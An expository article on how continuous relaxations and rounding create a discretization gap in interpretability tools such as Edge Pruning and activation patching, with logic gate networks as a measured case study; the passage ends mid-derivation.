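# When continuous relaxations of discrete choices mislead alignment tools

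## How a yes-or-no choice is made continuous, and what rounding can lose

A continuous relaxation replaces a choice among separate options with a quantity that can also take values in between. For example, to decide whether a connection in a neural network belongs to some mechanism, a researcher assigns it a number between 0 and 1 and lets an optimization method adjust the number. The technique comes from general machine learning, where engineers use it to shrink networks and compress their weights. Safety researchers now use it for questions such as which parts of a language model produce a behavior, or which words in a prompt make a model give harmful answers.

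Such questions eventually need a definite answer, because a connection is either in or out and a prompt that anyone can type consists of real words. The researcher therefore hardens (rounds) the relaxed solution, for example by keeping every connection whose number exceeds 0.5 and dropping the rest. The discretization gap is the difference in a result between the trained relaxed solution and the same solution after hardening. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026), which studies networks built from logic gates, uses the simplest version, the difference in accuracy before and after hardening. If the gap is large, the relaxed solution's good result does not carry over to the hardened solution, which is the one people will use.

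### What the tools choose among

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model stores a vector, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and its first layer receives these vectors along with information about position. The layers do arithmetic on whatever vectors they receive, so a researcher can skip the vocabulary and feed in a soft prompt, which is a sequence of freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to any text. Hardening a soft prompt means replacing each vector with the embedding of a real token, usually the nearest one, a step called projection.

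Inside the model, the choice is which connections to keep. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads the sum of all earlier outputs (the residual stream) and adds its own output to it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) write out each term of that sum, which turns the model into a computation graph. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that the researcher claims carries out a given task.

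The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which move information between positions in the text. Some of the 26 detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a further group copies the remaining name. The task is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because its results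 can be compared with existing work on the circuit.

Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a component matters. They replace an internal activation with its value on another input and measure how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored clean one. If this restores the answer "Paris", that component probably matters for producing it.

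Patching also works in the other direction, where corrupted activations are patched into a clean run to show which components the behavior needs. The two directions can disagree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an OR gate, where either of two components is enough to produce the output. Corrupting only one changes nothing, because the other still produces the output, so both look irrelevant.

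Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value. Zero replacement sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They switched to mean replacement, which uses the average activation over a reference set of sentences. Their reference sentences contained three unrelated names, so the average carried no information about the answer. Resampled replacement uses the activation from a corrupted prompt, as in the runs above.

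How an input is corrupted can change the findings even before any relaxation is applied. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping tokens with adding random noise to the token embeddings. When they looked for the layers that recall facts, the noise produced a peak two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states outside its normal range. The same concern applies to soft prompts, because their vectors need not match any token's embedding either.

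A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the whole model's output when everything outside the circuit has been replaced. Bhaskar and colleagues measure faithfulness by the KL divergence between the two outputs, a number that is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

### Why the search needs values in between

A model with n edges has 2ⁿ possible circuits, since each edge is either in or out. Thirty edges give more than a billion circuits. CodeLlama-13B, the largest model in which Bhaskar and colleagues looked for circuits, has 3.88 million edges, so its number of possible circuits has more than a million digits. The number of possible prompts is also very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Testing edges one at a time takes less compute than testing every circuit, but the number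 of steps still grows with the number of edges, and this method misses how edges interact, as the OR gate shows.

Neural network training avoids enumeration by following the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each adjustable number. A hard choice, such as keeping an edge whenever its score is above 0, has no useful slope. Moving the score from 2.0 to 2.1, or from −2.0 to −1.9, doesn't change the choice. The slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is infinite. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, conclude that no gradient can flow through a unit that makes such a choice.

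One method keeps the choices hard by drawing them at random and making the draws that did well more likely. Bengio and colleagues prove that an estimator of this type is correct on average, but it is noisy. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which makes the method poorly suited to problems with millions of edges.

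Hence the relaxation. For an edge that carries the activation y on the clean prompt and ỹ on the corrupted one, Bhaskar and colleagues feed the next component

z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

where z is the mask, a number between 0 and 1. At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 the replacement is complete. At z = 0.4 the component receives a blend that neither prompt produces. The output now changes smoothly with z, so a gradient exists.

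### Four ways to soften a choice

Relaxation methods differ in what they use in the forward pass, which computes the output, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The softmax with temperature is the simplest:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

Here ℓᵢ is a trainable score for option i, the sum runs over all options j, and τ is the temperature, a positive number. The weights pᵢ add up to 1. With two options scored 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. The forward pass blends all the options in these proportions, and the backward pass differentiates the same blend. After training, the option with the highest score gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.

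Gumbel-softmax adds randomness. Jang and colleagues define it as

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ), with gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

where πᵢ is the trainable probability of option i and uᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The reason for the odd-looking noise gᵢ is that whoever picks the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ picks option i with probability exactly πᵢ. The softmax then softens this pick. Near τ = 0 the samples are almost fully discrete but the gradients vary wildly from draw to draw; at high τ the gradients are steady and the samples are mush. Jang and colleagues start high and lower the temperature to a small value above 0. Both passes use the soft sample y. For evaluation they switch to fully discrete samples, and that switch is where a gap can open.

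For single masks there is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, introduced for removing weights from networks:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s·(ζ − γ) + γ))

The function sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. As before, u is a random number between 0 and 1, log α is the trainable parameter, and β is the temperature. The constants γ and ζ, for example −0.1 and 1.1, stretch the range of s slightly past 0 and 1. The clipping in the second line then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, about half of the draws are exactly 0 or 1. The forward and backward passes both use z, but the gradient with respect to log α is zero for a clipped draw.

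Despite its name, the hard concrete distribution can leave a mask with a value between 0 and 1. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute the mask as min(1, max(0, sigmoid(log α)·(ζ − γ) + γ)). With the constants above, this is a fraction whenever log α lies between about −2.4 and 2.4. A fraction is fine for their purpose, because they multiply the network's weight by it and keep the product. But deciding whether an edge is in the circuit still requires a threshold.

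The straight-through estimator takes another route and separates the two passes. Vilar and Saiz (2026), in *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, write it compactly:

output = stopgrad(y − ỹ) + ỹ

In this formula, y is the hard choice, ỹ is its soft counterpart, and stopgrad treats the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, leaving the hard choice. In the backward pass, only the last term contributes a gradient. Bengio and colleagues use a cruder version that backpropagates as if the threshold were the identity function. They call this estimator clearly biased and say that its gradient has the right sign with a single layer of threshold units, but not necessarily with more.

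A straight-through mask leaves nothing to round, because its forward pass already uses yes-or-no values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, finds circuits this way. It uses a step function in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass, and it replaces each deleted node with its mean value. The search can still go wrong, because the gradient belongs to a smooth function that the model is not computing. Gao and colleagues call their pruning imperfect because it kept some nodes that had a negligible effect on the task, which they removed by hand. In work on chemical simulation, Vilar and Saiz had to use soft forward passes for the first 16 of 80 training rounds on their largest problem, because the discrete changes were too coarse early in training.

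Which variant rounds best is an empirical matter, and Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026), in *GSQ*, have a clean comparison from model compression. Each weight in the first block of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to take one of four values. They trained the choice in four ways and measured the reconstruction error after hardening (in millionths, lower is better):

| | Soft forward pass | Hard forward pass (straight-through) |
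|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| Gumbel noise | 9.27 | 10.3 |

Noise mattered far more than whether the forward pass was soft or hard. Dadgarnia and colleagues attribute this to the weights' tendency, without noise, to settle around early choices, so that training stops exploring alternatives. The noise doesn't seem to need a Gumbel distribution, since Gaussian noise of the same variance did about as well in a separate test. The comparison covered one block of one model under one training schedule, so the ranking may not hold for circuits or prompts.

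### Three edges and a threshold

A small example shows how a perfect relaxed solution can round to a useless one. Suppose a model's output depends on three edges with masks z₁, z₂ and z₃:

output = min(1.2, z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

Each edge contributes up to 1, and the output saturates at 1.2. With all masks at 1, the full model outputs 1.2. A circuit should reproduce this value with as few edges as possible, and its error is the squared difference between its output and 1.2.

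Three masks of 0.4 add up to 1.2, so the relaxed error is 0. A threshold of 0.5 then removes all three edges, which drops the output to 0 and raises the error to 1.44, the maximum possible. Keeping any two edges whole would have given an output of min(1.2, 2) = 1.2 and an error of 0.

The size penalty steers training away from those two edges. The obvious way to relax "as few edges as possible" is to penalize the sum of the masks, which is 1.2 for the fractional solution and 2 for the two whole edges. Both solutions have an error of 0, so the training objective ranks the fractional one, which rounds to no edges, above the correct one. Other solutions also have a sum of 1.2.

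| Masks | Sum of masks | Error before rounding | Edges kept at 0.5 | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same relaxed score during training, so a run can end in any of them, depending on its starting point and on chance. The result also depends on the rounding threshold. At 0.3, the masks in the first row would round to all three edges, which is faithful but one edge larger than necessary.

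Bengio and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in 2013. They wanted each gate in a network to be open for about 10% of inputs and penalized departures from that average. The gates tended to stay near 0.1 on every input instead of opening fully on a tenth of them. Rounding at 0.5 then gave the wrong share of open gates, so they tuned the threshold until the share matched the target. For some variants, they also added noise during training to push the gates toward 0 or 1.

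The choice of penalty can help too. Louizos and colleagues penalize the probability that a mask is anything other than 0, which is close to counting edges. For a hard concrete mask that settles at 0.4, with β = 0.5 and the constants above, this probability is about 0.70. Three such masks have a total penalty of 2.1, while two edges that are firmly on and one that is firmly off have a total close to 2, so the solution with whole edges now has the slightly lower penalty. Random draws also favor whole edges, because two of them add up to 2, well above the required 1.2, whereas three masks around 0.4 fall below 1.2 whenever the draws come out low.

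There is a general limit on how much rounding can cost. *PEML* (2026), which describes a method that trains soft prompts and picks one architecture from several, states it as

|f(α\*) − f(α̂)| ≤ L·‖α\* − α̂‖

where f is the quantity of interest, α\* the relaxed solution, α̂ the rounded one, and L the steepest slope that f has anywhere. In the three-edge example L is √3 and the distance from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to (0, 0, 0) is 0.4·√3. Their product is 1.2, which is exactly the output that the rounding destroyed.

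Driving every choice close to 0 or 1 before rounding, as the inequality suggests, works when there are few choices. With many, the remaining small values add up. If a model sums over a thousand edges, each with a mask of 0.01, together they contribute 10, and rounding removes all of it even though every mask looked settled. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves for networks of logic gates that near-certainty in each choice does not guarantee a good hard network, and also divides the gap into finer parts.

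### Rounding a solution and predicting a switch

With masks and soft prompts, a researcher trains a relaxed solution and then rounds it. Attribution patching also uses a gradient, but involves no training or rounding of a fractional mask. The researcher runs the model unchanged and uses the gradient at that point to estimate the effect of fully switching an original activation to its replacement, which activation patching would measure by making the switch. Heimersheim and Nanda mention it as a fast approximation that helps with large models, where patching every component separately takes too long.

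A slope describes the effect of small changes to a mask, so it can mispredict the effect of switching edges fully on or off, as the same three edges show. In the full model, the masks add up to 3, far above the point where the output saturates, so the slope with respect to each mask is 0. This correctly predicts that removing any one edge leaves the output unchanged. Adding up the predictions for all three edges also gives no change, but removing all three lowers the output by 1.2. When all the edges have been removed, the slope is 1 per edge. This correctly predicts an output of 1 when one edge is restored, but it predicts 2 when two are restored, and the true output is 1.2.

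Strictly speaking, only masks and prompts have a discretization gap, which can be measured by running the hardened solution and comparing its result with the relaxed one. The matching check for attribution patching is to carry out the replacement and compare the outcome with the prediction. Some errors pass both checks. In an OR gate, for example, patching either component's corrupted activation into the clean run still shows no effect. This misleading result comes from testing one component at a time and would be the same without any relaxation.

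## Logic gate networks: the gap measured exactly

Differentiable logic gate networks are image classifiers built to run fast on cheap hardware. They are not safety tools, but they allow a more direct measurement of the discretization gap than circuits or prompts do. A researcher can score the same trained network on the same images just before and just after hardening, without retraining it, and the correct answers are not in dispute.

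A logic gate, such as AND or XOR, turns two yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, and there are 16 possible gates of this kind. Each unit in the network reads two outputs, a and b, from the layer before it, and training has to settle which of the 16 gates the unit applies. Felix Petersen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, relax both the gates and the choice among them. AND becomes the product a·b, XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, and the unit outputs a mixture of all 16:

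output = Σᵢ wᵢ·hᵢ(a, b)

Here hᵢ is a relaxed gate, and its weight wᵢ comes from a softmax over trainable scores. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. For the inputs 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.4, while the hardened unit, which keeps only AND, outputs 0. The last layer contains one group of units per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total output.

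The same method had already caused problems in the automatic design of neural networks. In differentiable architecture search (DARTS; Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2019), each connection carries a softmax mixture of candidate operations, and the designer keeps only the strongest one at the end. Because the final network differs from the one that was optimized, later methods sampled single operations during training or perturbed the weights to make the solution tolerate small changes. Designers could also retrain the chosen network, which recovered some of the lost performance. Logic gates have no parameters to retrain, as Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap*, so the gap persists.

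### How large the gap is

Yousefi and colleagues measure the gap as an absolute difference in accuracy. They trained networks with six layers of 64,000 units on several image collections, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color photographs in 10 and 100 categories). These are averages over five runs:

| Images scored | Soft accuracy | Hard accuracy | Gap in points |
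|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, training | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-100, training | 83.44% | 80.39% | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100, test | 23.86% | 23.10% | 0.76 |

The CIFAR-10 rows are a warning about where to measure. Anyone who checked only the training images would have concluded that hardening cost nothing.

In networks with 256,000 units per layer and 6, 8, 10 or 12 layers, the gap on CIFAR-10 grew with depth and took longer to close during training. This is probably partly because many units never settled on a gate. After training, 49.81% of units, mainly in the early layers, had weights about as spread out as those of an untrained unit. Hardening such a unit replaces a blend of gates with a nearly arbitrary one, which alters the inputs to every later layer. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026)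 attributes both the discretization errors and the trouble with depth to the way each unit's choice is parametrized, and proposes a more compact parametrization.

### Gumbel noise or hard choices

*Mind the Gap* combines Gumbel noise on the gate scores with a straight-through estimator. Together they cut the gap by 98%, and the modified network reached the ordinary network's best hard accuracy about 4.5 times faster.

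To separate the effects of the noise and the straight-through estimator, Yousefi and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with the noise but with a soft forward pass. Noise alone narrowed the gap. Adding the straight-through estimator narrowed it further but slightly slowed convergence. They did not test the fourth combination, hard choices without noise.

Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, ran all four. The table gives the peak gap from gate selection, in points of accuracy, for six-layer networks on a black-and-white version of MNIST at temperature 2:

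| | Soft forward pass | Hard forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 24 | 0 |
| Gumbel noise | 40 | 1 |

The zero follows from the design. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes the same for networks that choose their connections in this way. With noise, the gate drawn during training sometimes differs from the highest-scoring one, which leaves a small gap. The 40 is more surprising, because it means noise with a soft forward pass made things worse.

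The two papers disagree about why the combination works. Yousefi and colleagues argue that noise steers training toward flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters do little harm. Their approximation is

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + π²/(12τ²)·tr(H)

where τ is the temperature and tr(H) adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. Kim argues that the hard forward pass does the work. A soft unit can lower the training loss by hedging, that is, by blending gates none of which would do well alone, and a hard unit cannot.

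Kim's explanation looks stronger to me on the evidence, though not because of the 40.

At temperature 2 the formula predicts almost no smoothing, so that result hardly tests it. The temperature sweep in *Mind the Gap* is a better test. With hard forward passes, the gap stayed low at every temperature from 0.01 to 2, although the factor in front of tr(H) changes 40,000-fold over that range. The approximation also omits terms that grow as 1/τ³, so it is least reliable at the low temperatures where it predicts the most smoothing.

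Hard choices can also make accuracy collapse. In Kim's experiments, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 50% at low temperatures when noise was combined with straight-through gradients, while the version without noise remained stable.

### A gap below 0.1 points

In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) report a final gap below 0.1 percentage points with soft forward passes and no added noise. The gap was noticeable early in training and shrank as the gate weights concentrated.

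The choice of images could explain much of the difference from *Mind the Gap*. Fojcik and colleagues illustrate the effect with a training curve for MNIST, where the six-layer networks in the table above lost only 0.17 points. Their own networks are also shallow, with one to four layers, and most of them learn which earlier outputs each unit reads instead of using fixed random connections. A unit with useful inputs may settle on one gate more easily.

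Training speed may also explain the difference. Fojcik and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.075, against 0.01 in *Mind the Gap*, and Kim's analysis implies that a unit reaches a given confidence in fewer steps when the learning rate is higher. The 12-layer soft network in *Mind the Gap* was still improving when its 48 hours of training ran out, so some of its gap may reflect unfinished training. No experiment varies these factors one at a time. The two results are compatible, because a soft network can be rounded with almost no loss if it is shallow, the task is easy and its units have settled on a gate.

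### Hardening one layer at a time

Training can also switch a deep network to hard values one layer at a time. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* tracks how spread out the gate weights are in the first layer. Once the spread stops changing, it fixes each unit in that layer to its highest-weighted gate and continues training the layers above, which now receive only zeros and ones from it. It then repeats the process for the next layer. The last, non-convolutional layers stay soft until the end of training because they settle steadily without being fixed early.

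On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of the hardened network from 60.74% to 62.92% for a tiny model and from 65.27% to 66.87% for a small one. In a six-layer medium model, the gap shrank as the number of layers hardened during training rose from one to five. Hardening all the layers did not give the best accuracy, probably because it left too little of the network trainable.

Gerlach repeated the comparison on the small architecture and found a similar gain, from 64.63% to 65.99%, when the search for new connections stopped once hardening began, as in the original procedure. When the search continued, layer-by-layer hardening ended at 64.10%, slightly below the network that was rounded only at the end. Fixing all the gates at once partway through training did at least as well in both settings (66.12% and 66.41%), which suggests that time spent training with hard values matters more than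 the order in which the layers are hardened.

### Splitting the loss into parts

Kim scores the network at an intermediate stage to separate two possible sources of an accuracy drop at hardening. The selection gap is the change in accuracy from replacing each mixture with its top gate, still in relaxed form. The computation gap is the further change from replacing those relaxed gates with Boolean ones. If every input is 0 or 1, the computation gap is zero, because each relaxed gate then gives the same output as its Boolean version. The outputs can differ for gray pixels. With inputs of 0.6 and 0.7, the relaxed AND, a·b, gives 0.42, while rounding both inputs to 1 and then applying Boolean AND gives 1.

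Gerlach asks a broader question, namely how far the hardened network is from the best hard network that exists. The answer is a sum of three differences in loss:

- The training gap is the loss of the trained soft network minus the lowest loss any soft network can reach. It is never negative.
- The relaxation gap is the lowest soft loss minus the lowest hard loss. It is never positive, because every hard network is also a soft network with all its weight on single gates.
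- The discretization gap is the loss of the hardened network minus the loss of the trained soft network. It can have either sign.

The soft losses cancel in the sum, leaving the discrete optimality gap, which is the loss of the hardened network minus the lowest hard loss.

The three-edge example, with its target of 1.2, shows how the relative sizes of the gap's parts can reverse. Without the size penalty, the lowest squared error is 0 for both soft and hard masks, because two whole edges reach the target. In the last row, the output has no ceiling, so two whole edges overshoot the target and the best hard choice is a single edge, with a squared error of 0.04.

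| Trained masks | Training gap | Relaxation gap | Discretization gap | Discrete optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, no ceiling | 0 | −0.04 | 1.44 | 1.40 |

The masks in the second and third rows round to the same single edge, so both rows are equally far from the best answer. But the third row has a discretization gap of zero, because its masks were already whole numbers. Its error comes from a search that stopped too early, and comparing results before and after rounding cannot detect that.

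### Why a zero gap is not enough

In a real network, the discretization gap is easy to measure, but the discrete optimality gap can't be measured in practice. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Mind the Gap* have about 10^3,700,000 possible gate assignments, so nobody knows the lowest hard loss. Comparing training methods can at least show that a better hard network exists than the one a given method found.

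Such comparisons do reveal better networks. Gerlach tested the training method that Kim designed to keep the selection gap at zero. On the small architecture, it reached 63.32% with the connection search on and 64.11% with it off, while ordinary soft training followed by rounding reached 64.63%. On two other architectures, Kim's method was better by between half a point and one point. The weight-compression experiment by Dadgarnia and colleagues matches the result on the small architecture: straight-through training without noise had a larger final error than soft training with noise had after rounding.

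Confident choices don't guarantee a small gap either, as the thousand edges with masks of 0.01 showed. Gerlach's proof relies on the same effect. Each of N units puts a weight of m/N on "always 1" and the rest on "always 0", and the network scales the sum of their outputs so that m ones give the ideal prediction. The soft network therefore predicts perfectly, but once N exceeds 2m, rounding sets every unit to 0. If the ideal prediction is 0.64, rounding raises the squared loss by 0.4096 however large N is. A hard network with exactly m ones would be optimal.

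Gates could instead be chosen by their effect on the loss rather than by their weight. Ruochen Wang and colleagues proposed this for architecture search in 2021, after finding that an operation's weight may not reflect its contribution. Gerlach tried a low-compute version that uses the gradient to predict how fixing one unit to a given gate would change the loss. For the gate that already had the largest weight, the predictions ranked the true effects well, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 across the convolutional layers of the small network. When the gradient was also used to pick the gate, the correlations were negative, between −0.24 and −0.63.

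Much of this is due to the size of the switch, since a gradient is reliable only for small changes. The median squared change in a unit's output was about 0.000003 when it switched to its top-weighted gate and 0.42 when it switched to the gate ranked highest by gradient.

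## Edge Pruning: circuits from rounded edge masks

Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning in 2024 as a way to find circuits in language models. Like the logic gate networks, it trains soft choices and rounds them at the end. Training changes only the masks on the edges and leaves the model's weights frozen.

### A separate input for every component

In an ordinary transformer, all the components of a layer read the same residual stream. That leaves no place for edge masks, because a mask belongs to one sender and one reader. If the output of head A should reach head B but not head C, then B and C need different sums. Edge Pruning therefore stores all earlier outputs in a list, called a disentangled residual stream, and adds them up afresh for each reader. Component i receives

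input to i = Σⱼ (zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ)

where j runs over all earlier components, yⱼ is the output of component j in the masked run, and ỹⱼ is its stored output on the corrupted prompt. The list takes a lot of memory. A GPT-2 run took about 45 minutes on one GPU, while each CodeLlama-13B run took around 35 hours on 32 of them.

Bhaskar and colleagues fill removed edges with corrupted activations, rather than zeros, to keep the sums within the model's normal range. Half-open edges weaken this protection. Suppose a component outputs x², and the activation it reads is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The component outputs 1 whether the edge is kept or removed, but at z = 0.5 it receives the average, 0, and outputs 0. Training could produce a half-open edge that switches the component off, which neither keeping nor removing the edge can do. Real components are more complicated,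 but they are also nonlinear, so their output for a blend of two activations need not lie between their outputs for each one.

The masks follow the hard concrete distribution. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the full model plus a sparsity term:

λ₁·(t − s) + λ₂·(t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity, meaning the share of edges removed, and t is the target. Training updates the masks to lower the loss and the two multipliers to raise it, so the pressure to reach the target grows while the sparsity misses it. In the GPT-2 experiments, t rose from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tend to end slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set t above 1, an impossible sparsity, to increase the pressure.

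Training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node and multiplied each edge's mask by that of its sender. A node mask of 0 therefore removes all of the node's outgoing edges. The product also makes rounding less predictable. If an edge and its sender both have masks of 0.7, the edge passes on 49% of the clean signal during training. Rounding each mask at 0.5 would keep the edge fully, but rounding the product would remove it.

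### Choosing the threshold by the average mask

Bhaskar and colleagues searched for the rounding threshold at which the fraction of edges kept equals the average mask value. The result was usually between 0.2 and 0.8, though the paper's main text gives 0.5 as an example. If every mask were exactly 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 would match the average without any search, so some masks were probably still fractional when training ended. The paper doesn't report how many.

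This rule preserves the total signal better than a fixed threshold does. In the three-edge example, the masks of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.39 add up to 1.2, so the rule keeps about one edge. That leaves an error of 0.04, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would remove all three edges and leave an error of 1.44. If a thousand edges have masks near 0.01, the masks add up to about 10, so the rule keeps about ten edges, while the threshold would keep none.

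But matching the total preserves the output only if the edges are interchangeable. One edge in a language model may carry a name and another its position, and fully opening the first does not make up for losing the second. Because the rule uses only the masks and not the circuit's output, it also can't show that the three-edge example needs two edges.

### What the rounded circuits achieved

The main alternative in 2024 was ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues had published a year earlier. It goes through the edges one by one, replaces each with its corrupted activation, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a set amount. At every step, each edge is either fully kept or fully replaced. The other alternative, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge and keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

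Earlier work had scored circuits on the same examples used to find them. Bhaskar and colleagues held out separate test sets, with 36,084 sentences for a version of the IOI task that has 30 sentence templates. At a sparsity of about 96.6%, the three methods compared as follows (lower KL divergence is better):

| Method | Choices during the search | KL, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 200 examples |
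|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Hard, one edge at a time | 0.92 | too slow to run | 5.2 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | One gradient estimate per edge | 3.47 | 3.78 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | Soft, all edges together | 0.25 | 0.20 | 46 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than random guessing between them. ACDC uses no relaxation, so its errors can't come from a discretization gap. They most likely arise because it judges each edge separately and in a fixed order. On this task, a relaxed search followed by rounding clearly beat a search over discrete choices. The advantage was much smaller on two simpler tasks, one with a single IOI template and one about choosing "he" or "she".

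Another test used Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into small transformers, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered every edge for two programs, one that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence and one that reverses a list. These models have only two and three layers. For the list program, Bhaskar and colleagues first had trouble setting the strength of the sparsity pressure and solved it with a longer run of 6,000 steps. Rounding can therefore recover exactly the right circuit, but a much larger model has no known circuit to guide the choice of settings.

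The largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges in this graph. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", given either an instruction or three solved examples.

| Prompt | Edges in circuit | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

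Both circuits use less than 0.04% of the model's edges. Accuracy makes them look closer to the model than they are. The instruction circuit was 2.75 points less accurate than the model but gave a different answer on 10% of the expressions, so some of the changes must have corrected a mistake or swapped one wrong answer for another. The two circuits share 653 edges, and these alone reached 72.50% accuracy with the instruction and 68.25% with the solved examples.

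### The missing soft score

All these scores are for rounded masks. Bhaskar and colleagues define the circuit as the edges that remain after rounding, and they test it with every other edge fully corrupted. The documentation for their code, princeton-nlp's *Edge Pruning*, also places the threshold search in the evaluation step. The published results are therefore about real circuits and do not depend on partly open edges.

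Neither the paper nor its appendices report how the masks scored before rounding, so readers can't calculate the discretization gap, but the published scores do limit how large it can be. KL divergence is never negative, so rounding can have added at most 0.25 to it in the IOI experiment with 200 examples and 0.20 in the one with 100,000. Agreement with the full model can't exceed 100%, so rounding can have lowered it by at most 10 and 8.75 percentage points for the CodeLlama circuits. The actual losses may be much smaller, and rounding may even have helped. Measuring its effect would take one extra evaluation with the threshold switched off.

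As with logic gates, a small gap would not mean that the circuit is the best one of its size. Twelve runs from different random starts produced circuits with similar sparsity and KL divergence, but not the same edges.

### Edges that settle at a best magnitude

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) object to training the mask values directly with a penalty on their size. They expect the masks to get stuck at whatever magnitude gives the best output instead of moving to 0 or 1, like the three masks of 0.4 in the earlier example.

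Hard concrete masks partly avoid this because their values are sampled randomly during training, and many of the samples are exactly 0 or 1. Yet in Li and Janson's experiments, many edges still had parameters around zero after 10,000 batches, so it was still unclear whether they belonged in the circuit. Adding edges with parameters between −1 and 0.5 to the circuit generally made no difference to its performance. Most of the undecided edges therefore seem to have been unimportant, so rounding them in either direction does little harm.

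Their alternative, uniform gradient sampling, gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. The method minimizes the average loss over circuits sampled with these probabilities, where each edge is either fully included or fully excluded. It uses partial edges only to obtain gradients.

For each edge, the training signal should be the loss with the edge minus the loss without it, averaged over draws of the others. Measuring this directly would take separate runs for each of the 32,491 edges in Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2. They use a basic fact of calculus instead. If α is the share of the clean activation that passes through the edge, then

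L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ (∂L/∂α) dα

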